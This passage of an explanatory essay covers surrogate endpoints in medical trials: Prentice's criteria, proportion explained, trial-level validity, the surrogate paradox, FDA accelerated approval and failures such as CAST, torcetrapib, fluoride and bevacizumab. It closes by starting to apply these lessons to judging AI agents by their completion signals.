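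where f is a probability distribution. In words, the treatment has no effect on the surrogate exactly when it has no effect on the true endpoint. The definition doesn't require the two effects to be of similar size, or even to point in the same direction. Prentice chose this modest requirement because it is easier to apply than a numerical one.

Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians check four conditions instead:

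- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate helps to predict the true endpoint.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

The last condition, which we can call the independence condition, contains the main idea that the surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect on the true endpoint.

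Prentice uses mammography trials to show how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Among women without an advanced diagnosis, the death rate from breast cancer must be the same with and without screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The rate must also be the same with and without screening among women who do have an advanced diagnosis. This requires a narrow definition, because a broad one might include tumours that screening had caught early enough to treat more successfully. It isn't obvious that any definition meets both requirements.

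A measure can also be a good surrogate for one treatment and a bad one for another. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice considers it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits might be a suitable surrogate in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer, because the pill could work without anyone smoking less.

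### Why the independence condition is hard to establish

Buyse and Molenberghs tested the conditions on a trial of interferon-α, a drug for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on a vision chart after one year, and the proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug turned out to be harmful. The table shows how many of the 190 patients reached the true endpoint.

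| Vision after six months | Placebo | Interferon-α |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost two lines or more | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| All patients | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |

The first three conditions hold. The drug increased both early and later loss of vision, and patients with early loss were far more likely to reach the true endpoint. The independence condition requires the two percentages to be equal within the first row and within the second. They aren't, but the difference that remained after adjusting for the surrogate could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34).

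Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the condition holds, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. If that is all a surrogate needs to pass, a bad surrogate is more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one. The test is therefore useful for rejecting surrogates but not for approving them.

Requiring the treatment to have a clear effect on the true endpoint creates another difficulty. In two trials of ovarian cancer treatments, Buyse and colleagues found that the effect on survival fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.079), so the surrogate technically failed this requirement. They point out that this will often happen, because researchers look for a surrogate when they don't have convincing evidence about the true endpoint.

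Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept. The independence condition implies that patients with the same surrogate value face the same risk, however they reached it. But someone whose blood pressure has just come down may still have damage from years of high pressure. Prentice cites a large prevention trial that improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

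### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for all of it. Their measure, the proportion explained, is

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

Here β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If the independence condition holds, β_S is 0 and PE is 1.

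In the cholestyramine trial, the drug changed the log odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, the effect was −0.131. The estimated proportion of the effect explained by cholesterol was therefore about half, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The data were consistent with cholesterol explaining almost none of the effect or all of it, and the upper limit has no sensible meaning as a proportion.

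The interval is so wide because PE divides by β, which trials rarely measure precisely. The drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate needs an effect at least four times its standard error. If a surrogate explains the whole effect, then under their most favourable assumptions, a trial with an effect of four standard errors has a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half. With two standard errors, the chance is 39%.

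A good surrogate can also score low because of how researchers measure it. Freedman and colleagues note that a person's cholesterol varies between readings, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of cholesterol's influence. A reading at one year also can't fully represent more than seven years of treatment.

PE has a further problem that a larger trial wouldn't solve, which is that it isn't really a proportion. In the ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues obtained a PE of 1.34, because the estimated effect on survival changed direction after adjustment. Buyse and Molenberghs show what the measure contains when both endpoints are continuous and on a standardised scale:

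PE = ρ × α / β

Here α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and ρ is the correlation between the two endpoints among patients who receive the same treatment. A correlation of only 0.5 gives a PE of 1 if the treatment affects the surrogate twice as strongly as the true endpoint. A perfect correlation gives a PE of 0.5 if the treatment affects the true endpoint twice as strongly. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommended reporting the correlation and the ratio β/α separately.

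### Evidence from many trials

The correlation ρ concerns individual patients, while the ratio β/α concerns the average effects of a treatment. Buyse and colleagues extended both ideas to data from several trials. Their model first estimates two effects in each trial i:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

For patient j in trial i, S_ij and T_ij are the two endpoints, and Z_ij is 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the comparison. The μ terms are the averages without the new treatment. The treatment changes the surrogate by α_i and the true endpoint by β_i, and the ε terms are the differences between individual patients that remain. In the simplest version, two squared correlations then summarise how good the surrogate is:

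R²_individual = Corr(ε_S, ε_T)²

R²_trial = Corr(α_i, β_i)²

Individual-level validity measures how well the surrogate predicts a patient's true endpoint after accounting for treatment. Trial-level validity measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. Both range from 0 to 1. A doctor needs individual-level validity to predict how a particular patient will fare, while a regulator needs trial-level validity to decide whether a new drug works.

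One large trial can estimate individual-level validity with precision, because every patient contributes a pair of values. In the ovarian cancer data, the correlation between time to progression and survival was 0.944 (confidence interval 0.94 to 0.95). But a trial comparing two treatments gives only one pair of treatment effects, α on progression and β on survival, however many patients take part. In these data the ratio β/α was 0.65. Using that ratio to predict the effect of another treatment assumes that the new treatment will fall on the straight line through the origin and this single point.

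Buyse and colleagues had data from four trials with 1,194 patients in total. Four trials were too few for their method, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. This made the calculation possible, but every unit compared the same two drug combinations, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

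Random error in small trials can also hide a real relationship. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level validity to changes in software based on language models. In its example, the true R² is 0.6, but only 80% of the variation in the measured surrogate effects and 50% of the variation in the measured outcome effects is real, so the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A statistician has to correct for this error before rejecting a surrogate, and needs enough trials to estimate the corrected value with any confidence.

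Schultzberg also proves that trial-level validity and the independence condition don't imply each other. For example, the surrogate might capture the whole effect in every trial, but its relationship to the true endpoint might vary so much between trials that a new treatment's large effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the true endpoint.

Blood pressure is one of the better-supported surrogates. Manyara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths, though the benefits differed between classes of drug. They add that this evidence doesn't establish blood pressure as a surrogate for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves around the kidneys. Many cancer surrogates have weaker support.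 In a review that Manyara and colleagues cite, 52% of the surrogates had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less, meaning they accounted for at most about half of the variation in treatment effects, and only 23% reached 0.85.

### How large an effect is large enough?

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of the same name, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows researchers to predict, with reasonable confidence, a benefit on the true endpoint. This measure can help doctors judge whether a drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg will prevent strokes, which they can't determine from an R² of 0.7.

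Suppose past trials suggest that each 1 mmHg reduction in blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke by 3%, and the 95% prediction interval for a new treatment extends 12 percentage points to either side of the predicted reduction in risk. These numbers are invented, and real intervals usually get wider for unusually large or small effects. If a treatment lowers blood pressure by x mmHg, the lower end of the interval is 3x − 12, which is above zero when x is greater than 4, so the threshold is 4 mmHg.

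| Reduction in blood pressure | Predicted reduction in stroke risk | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg | 9% | −3% to 21% |
| 4 mmHg | 12% | 0% to 24% |
| 6 mmHg | 18% | 6% to 30% |

A drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg will probably prevent strokes, but past trials can't rule out that it causes some. With a less reliable surrogate, the interval might extend 30 points to either side. The threshold would then be 10 mmHg, so even a drug that lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg would need a trial that counted strokes.

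The new trial also measures the reduction in blood pressure with some error, so a cautious researcher would require the whole confidence interval for that reduction to lie above the 4 mmHg threshold. An estimate of 6 mmHg with an interval from 4.5 to 7.5 would pass, but the same estimate with an interval from 3 to 9 would not. Meeting this requirement takes more patients than showing that the drug lowers blood pressure at all.

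### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still harm patients on average. The statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia described this surrogate paradox in 2007. The simplest cause is a side effect. If a drug prevents 20 deaths by lowering blood pressure but causes 30 by damaging the liver, it kills more people than it saves, and measuring blood pressure won't detect the liver damage.

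The paradox can also occur without any side effect. In an invented trial of a blood pressure drug, each group has 1,000 patients, 700 of whom have healthy arteries. Over five years, 90% of these 700 survive if their blood pressure is controlled and 60% if it isn't. The other 300 have narrowed arteries and need higher pressure to keep blood flowing to the brain. Of these, 50% survive if their blood pressure is controlled and 70% if it isn't.

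Suppose the drug makes no difference to the patients with healthy arteries, 490 of whom have controlled pressure with or without it. Among the patients with narrowed arteries, it raises the number with controlled pressure from 60 to 240.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with controlled pressure | 550 | 730 |
| Survivors among them | 471 (86%) | 561 (77%) |
| Patients with uncontrolled pressure | 450 | 270 |
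| Survivors among them | 294 (65%) | 168 (62%) |
| All survivors | 765 | 729 |

The drug increases the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 55% to 73%. In both groups, patients with controlled pressure are more likely to survive. Controlling everyone's pressure would save lives on average, because most patients have healthy arteries. Yet the drug causes 36 additional deaths because it changes blood pressure only in patients who are harmed by the change.

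A trial that recorded only blood pressure would look like a success. Recording survival as well would reveal the problem. Among patients with controlled pressure, 86% survive without the drug and 77% with it, so the independence condition fails.

When a surrogate has only two values, the independence condition rules out this paradox, because the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is then simply

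[P(T = 1 | S = 1) − P(T = 1 | S = 0)] × [P(S = 1 | Z = 1) − P(S = 1 | Z = 0)].

If both factors are positive, so is the effect. This is no longer guaranteed when the surrogate can take three or more values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example where the independence condition holds perfectly. If we read T = 1 as recovery, patients with a low, middle or high surrogate value recover in 20%, 50% and 80% of cases, whichever treatment they receive. The treatment raises the share of patients with a high value from 30% to 50%, but it also raises the share with a low value from 10% to 30%. As a result, 56% recover in both groups. A researcher who reported only the increase in high values would claim a benefit that doesn't exist. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox remains possible under Prentice's criterion and several stricter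 ones.

Even when a treatment's average effect is positive, some patients may be worse off. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example with binary endpoints in which the independence condition holds but the treatment still harms individual patients. The condition compares groups, so it can't show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited.

### Comparing the same patients under both treatments

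The independence condition also has a more basic weakness. Testing it means comparing treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same surrogate value, and these patients may differ in other ways. Someone whose blood pressure stays high despite a drug may be sicker than someone whose pressure is high without one. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but not after researchers have sorted patients by something the treatment can change.

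Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids this comparison. It groups patients by the surrogate values they would have with and without the treatment, S(1) and S(0), and compares outcomes within each group. A patient's group doesn't depend on which treatment they receive, so comparisons within a group are fair. Frangakis and Rubin require a surrogate to satisfy causal necessity, which means that the treatment can't affect the true endpoint in patients whose surrogate it doesn't affect.

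Suppose the drug in the invented trial never causes anyone to lose control of their pressure. Then 180 patients, all with narrowed arteries, have their pressure controlled only if they take the drug. Of these, 126 survive without the drug and 90 survive with it, which accounts for all 36 additional deaths. Nobody else's survival changes, so causal necessity holds even though the drug is harmful. A surrogate therefore has to meet a second requirement, which Manyara and colleagues describe as predicting the true endpoint well in a future study that measures only the surrogate.

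The main practical problem is that each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so researchers never observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same patient. They can't identify the 180 directly and have to rely on further assumptions or additional data.

### Current practice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts surrogates under two legal standards. A surrogate that is "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, after which companies have to confirm the benefit in further trials. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, which the agency has to update every six months, lists examples of both. In November 2026, it listed blood pressure for traditional approval of hypertension drugs, and a reduction in amyloid plaques in the brain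 for accelerated approval of antibodies against Alzheimer's disease.

An entry in the table doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept the same surrogate for another drug. The decision depends on the disease, the patients, the available treatments and how the drug works. For men with osteoporosis, for example, a company can use bone density as the main endpoint only after showing that the drug reduces spinal fractures in women after menopause. The FDA also removes a surrogate that supported accelerated approval if later trials fail to show the expected benefit.

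Many surrogates in the table lack the evidence from multiple trials that the statistical methods call for. According to the medical news service MDedge, a study in *JAMA* examined 37 of the table's surrogates for diseases other than cancer and found that most had no published meta-analysis confirming their link to an outcome that matters to patients. These surrogates may still be reliable, since a rare disease may have too few trials for such an analysis. Regulators therefore often rely on biological reasoning and the results of individual trials.

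Under current reporting standards, researchers should disclose these gaps. In July 2024, Manyara and colleagues published CONSORT-Surrogate, an 11-item extension of a widely used checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers who follow it should name the outcome that the surrogate replaces and describe the evidence that the surrogate is valid for this treatment and these patients, or state that there is none. They should also say whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms, and how they plan to confirm the result on the true endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a companion checklist, covers the plans that researchers write before a trial starts.

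Of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as their main outcome, only 37 had reports that discussed whether the surrogate was valid. The checklist doesn't require researchers to change their trials or specify a validation method or a minimum R². Its item numbers follow the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which a new edition replaced in 2025.

One item covers whether the researchers told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published trial report to use as an example, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol.

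## How did trusted substitute measures fail in medicine?

Several treatments have improved a surrogate that doctors trusted and then failed in trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or fractures. In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four causal routes to such a failure. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides, reprints their diagrams:

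- The surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Heavy smokers often have yellow fingers, but scrubbing off the stains won't prevent lung cancer, because smoking causes both.
- The treatment affects only one of several paths. The disease also harms patients in ways that don't involve the surrogate, and the treatment leaves those untouched.
- The treatment's benefit bypasses the surrogate. A trial that measured only the surrogate could then reject a useful treatment.
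- The treatment has other effects of its own, such as damage to an organ that the disease doesn't involve.

A treatment may fail to help patients because the surrogate it changes is not on the causal path, but that doesn't explain why more of them die. Extra deaths suggest that the treatment harms patients in some other way or, as in the invented blood pressure trial, that changing the surrogate is bad for some of them.

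### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in June 1987.

The trial's design favoured the drugs. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The trial had a formal statistical limit for benefit but only an advisory one for harm, according to DeMets.

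The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months, and the table breaks them down by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
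| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.4 times as likely to die, although the surrogate measure had improved in all of them before the randomised stage. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder problems gave no warning of the higher death rate.

CAST is the clearest example of a treatment with harmful effects of its own. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference to survival. The drugs must have done harm in some other way, though the researchers couldn't say how. Eleven patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock, compared with 3 on placebo, while non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The drugs may therefore have made a new attack harder to survive.

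The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which also suppresses the beats. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. In the long-term stage, irregular heartbeats caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests with moricizine and 42 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

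People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) noted in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* that it was uncertain whether HDL raised this way would work as it should. Expectations were still high, partly because CETP blockers can raise HDL by 50% to 100%.

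The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or to atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But Pfizer stopped the trial early after an interim count showed 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, MDedge reported. In the final analysis, patients on torcetrapib died at 1.58 times the rate of those on atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). They had heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate.

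American Medical News (2007) listed the possible explanations soon after the trial stopped. The toxicity might be specific to torcetrapib, which would not discredit HDL as a surrogate. Or raising HDL might not protect anyone, which would mean that HDL is not on the causal path. Other explanations fell between these two, such as the possibility that blocking CETP produces poor-quality HDL.

The trial provided some evidence of toxicity. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. The rise in blood pressure did not clearly explain the deaths, because patients whose pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). In a commentary on the trial, Rader noted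 that patients on torcetrapib whose HDL rose more similarly had fewer cardiovascular events.

Neither pattern shows what the drug did, because both compare patients within the torcetrapib group, and randomisation did not balance those comparisons. Patients who took their tablets reliably would have had larger rises in both HDL and blood pressure, and they may also have looked after themselves better in other ways. This explanation fits the changes in blood chemistry less well, because patients whose potassium fell by more than the median were more likely to die, and we would expect reliable tablet-takers to be less likely to die.

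Torcetrapib therefore probably had harmful effects of its own. HDL could still be a poor surrogate, because raising it might not prevent heart disease even with a safe drug. ILLUMINATE couldn't distinguish between these explanations, since every patient whose HDL was raised by torcetrapib was also exposed to any toxic effects of the drug.

### Fluoride and bone density

Older women with low bone density break more bones. Most drugs available around 1990 only slowed bone loss, but sodium fluoride makes the body form new bone, so it looked like a way to reverse osteoporosis. In a four-year trial, Riggs and his team randomly assigned 202 women who had already had spinal fractures to take 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Both groups also took calcium.

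| | Fluoride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| New fractures of the spine | 163 | 136 |
| New fractures elsewhere | 72 | 24 |
| Women with side effects serious enough to reduce the dose | 54 | 24 |

Fluoride increased median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The difference in spinal fractures could be due to chance, but the threefold increase in other fractures was unlikely to be. Many of these other fractures were incomplete, but the women on fluoride still had twice the risk of complete ones, according to *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990), an editorial published with the trial.

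Lindsay explained why denser bone might break more easily. Fluoride enters the mineral crystals in bone and changes their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganised, like the immature bone that forms before the body remodels it. A density scan measures the amount of mineral but doesn't show how well it is arranged. The choice of scan site also mattered, because density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone, and a scan of the spine alone would have missed that loss.

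This again fits a treatment with effects that the surrogate misses, since fluoride increased the quantity of bone but apparently damaged its quality. Lindsay also had a more general doubt, which was that osteoporosis breaks the fine struts inside bone, and adding mineral may not reconnect them, whichever drug a patient takes. If it doesn't, density would be a poor surrogate for any treatment that rebuilds bone. The same editorial accepted that density scans could predict which women would have fractures. This is consistent with Lindsay's doubt, because a measure can have good individual-level validity but poor trial-level validity.

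The dose was also disputed. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, reanalysed the data and followed 50 of the women on fluoride for up to six years. The rate of spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 women per year as average spinal density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 g/cm², but it was 52 at 1.6 g/cm². They suggested that lower doses might prevent some spinal fractures. On this reading, density was a useful surrogate until the drug raised it too high or too fast.

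That comparison isn't randomised, so women whose density rose a lot may have differed from the others in ways that affect fractures. Pooled trials offer little support for its result. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine*, a review of 11 trials with 1,429 participants, found no clear reduction in spinal fractures after four years (relative risk 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.14). The risk of other fractures was 1.85 times as high with fluoride, and rose further at higher doses. The interval for spinal fractures doesn't rule out a modest benefit from a low dose.

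### Bevacizumab and tumour growth

Tumours release a protein called VEGF, which stimulates the new blood vessels they need to grow. Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks VEGF. *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Miller, Wang and colleagues, 2007) reported the E2100 trial, which randomly assigned 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

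Adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy increased median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end of the analysis, 243 of 347 patients on bevacizumab had died (70%), as had 240 of 326 on chemotherapy alone (74%). Subtracting median progression-free survival from median overall survival gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that patients on bevacizumab lived about 15 months after their cancer grew, compared with 19 months for the others.

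An advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, but the FDA granted accelerated approval two months later. Genentech, the manufacturer, had to confirm the benefit with two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON-1. Pazdur (2010) reports the results in an internal FDA memo, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. The hazard ratio in the table compares how quickly patients' cancers progressed, and a value below 1 favours bevacizumab.

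| Trial | Chemotherapy | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 (Miller and colleagues) | Paclitaxel | 5.9 months | 0.60 |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON-1 | A taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

None of these trials found a significant gain in survival. Pazdur suggested that the E2100 result the FDA relied on might have been a "random high", because the trial had stopped early with 65% of the planned events. Early stopping doesn't fully explain the large gain, which was still 5.9 months in the final published analysis of 624 events. The trials' hazard ratios also agree much better than their gains in months. A later trial of the same combination suggests that E2100's gain was large because its comparison group did poorly. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports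 that patients on bevacizumab in the later trial did about as well as those in E2100, at 11.0 months, but patients on chemotherapy alone did better, at 8.8 months.

Part of the failure was therefore in the surrogate result itself, because later trials didn't reproduce the large delay in tumour growth. The rest best fits a treatment that acts on only one of several ways the disease leads to death. Bevacizumab slowed the growth visible on scans, which accounted for most of the recorded progression, but the cancer still killed patients at about the same time. The drug also had harmful effects. In E2100, severe high blood pressure affected 15% of patients on bevacizumab and none of those not taking it, and Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of trial patients to the drug.

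Many patients in the comparison groups of bevacizumab trials later received the drug, which could have hidden a survival benefit. In AVADO, 40% of patients took it as a second treatment, according to *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*. E2100 didn't allow patients to switch and also found no clear survival benefit, though its data were consistent with anything from a 28% reduction in the death rate to a 5% increase.

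The FDA revoked the drug's approval for breast cancer on November 18, 2011, nearly four years after granting it. But The Hospitalist (2011) reported that more than 80 countries still approved the drug for that use.

### When a surrogate misses a benefit

None of these four cases shows a benefit that the surrogate failed to capture. Such benefits are harder to discover because a developer will probably abandon a drug that doesn't improve the surrogate, and nobody will find out whether it would have saved lives.

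DeMets describes a diabetes trial that tested whether strict control of blood sugar protects eyesight, following 1,441 patients for an average of six years. One possible surrogate was the number of microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. Early on, the trend in microaneurysms was worse with strict control, but longer follow-up showed that strict control clearly reduced loss of vision and the need for laser surgery. If researchers had relied on the early eye measurements, they might have rejected a treatment that works.

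### How often cancer surrogates predict survival

These four failures don't show how often surrogate measures fail, because textbooks mostly cover the dramatic cases. Cancer research provides broader evidence. In Prasad and colleagues' 2015 review, few surrogates had a high trial-level correlation with survival. A follow-up review found low or modest correlations for most surrogates, according to Links Medicus' *Association Between Surrogate End-points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2019).

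Regulators often approve drugs without such evidence. For 14 of 25 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, researchers could find no formal analysis of how closely the surrogate tracked survival. Only four had the most robust kind of analysis, and all four showed a correlation of 0.7 or less. Traditional approvals had somewhat stronger support. Fifteen of the 30 had a robust analysis, and three of those showed a correlation of at least 0.85.

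*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates usually work for individual patients but much less often across trials. The paper argues that simpler causes are enough to explain this, although researchers tend to look for a biological reason, such as a drug that shrinks the original tumour but not its offshoots. Besides the direct effects and shared risk factors described earlier, another simple cause is that doctors may change a patient's treatment because of the surrogate. This is routine in cancer care, where a scan that shows growth usually leads to a new drug.

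### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for serious conditions that lacked good treatments, and required companies to confirm the benefit later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that the initial trials are often small and lack a comparison group. It reports that nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trials.

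*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%), so at least nine of the conversions happened without such evidence.

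This was possible because a confirmatory trial can measure a surrogate too. Liu and colleagues found that, of all 48 conversions of drugs approved since 2013, 19 relied on overall survival, 28 relied on tumour growth or shrinkage, and one was granted despite a negative trial. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approval and found that the confirmatory trials for 23 (61%) used only surrogates as their main measures. A second trial that measures a surrogate can catch a chance result, as AVADO and RIBBON-1 did, but it can't show whether slower tumour growth leads to longer life.

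A later analysis, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, covers a longer period, from 1992 to 2022, and counts trials instead of approvals. A survival benefit was shown in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials (33%), and quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 trials that reported on it (40%). More trials, 46 of 98, were rated as having a high benefit on a scale from the European Society for Medical Oncology, so ratings on that scale must also depend on other results.

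These figures are a lower limit on how many of the drugs help patients, because some trials were too small or too short to detect longer survival, and in others the comparison group later switched to the new drug. Even so, patients often take a drug for years without anyone knowing whether it helps them. Congress has since given the FDA more authority to withdraw such drugs quickly, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

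### Surrogates that held up

Lowering blood pressure doesn't make most patients feel better, but trials have shown that it prevents strokes and heart attacks. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that new blood pressure drugs therefore only have to be shown to lower it. The evidence comes from several classes of drug that work in different ways, as in the meta-analysis of 123 trials mentioned earlier. If one class had prevented strokes through some other effect, the others should not have shown the same relationship.

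In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood has proved more useful than the CD4 count as a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists viral load, as a surrogate for the development of AIDS, among those that regulators in the United States and Europe accept. This fits the biology, because the virus causes the disease, whereas a falling CD4 count is one of the results. A drug that suppresses the virus acts near the start of the causal path, before that path branches into the different ways AIDS harms people.

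A surrogate that has been reliable for past drugs can still mislead when a new drug has harmful side effects. LDL cholesterol is on the same list as viral load, and torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter. A regulator who judged torcetrapib by both LDL and HDL would have seen two encouraging results, even though the drug increased deaths.

### The cost of waiting

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials that count deaths or heart attacks are long and large partly because many things besides the treatment affect how long someone lives, which makes the treatment's effect harder to detect. Some patients can't wait that long. Pazdur puts median survival with metastatic breast cancer at 18 to 24 months. The FDA allowed a median of 49 months to complete the confirmatory trials for the 38 drugs in the Medicare study, so most people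 diagnosed with the disease on the day of an accelerated approval would die before such a trial ended.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* allows a rough estimate of how much time patients gain from early access. Where a confirmatory trial showed longer survival, full approval came a median of 2.15 years after accelerated approval. Without accelerated approval, patients might have waited about that long for a drug that would have extended their lives. The wait could have been shorter, though, because patients join a randomised trial more readily when they can't get the drug any other way.

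Where the trial showed no survival benefit, the median was 3.70 years. So patients tend to spend longest on the drugs with the weakest evidence. Their experience can't make up for that weakness, because no patient sees what would have happened without the drug. Many patients and families told the FDA that bevacizumab had helped, and Pazdur accepted that some of them might be right. But the patients had taken it with chemotherapy, and the trials offered no way to tell in advance who would benefit.

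## Which lessons from medicine apply to agents' completion signals?

A company that upgrades its AI agent can judge the new version by what the agent reports or by what happens, much as a drug regulator can look at tumour scans or wait for survival data. In this analogy, the completion signal is the surrogate endpoint, the verified effect is the true endpoint, and the change of model, prompt or tool is the treatment. Each run is a patient, and a randomised comparison of two versions is a trial. The company still has to choose the true endpoint. For the $80 refund, it could be a record at the payment company or the money in the customer's account, and a signal that predicts the record may not predict whether the customer has the money.

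### Judging a run and judging an upgrade

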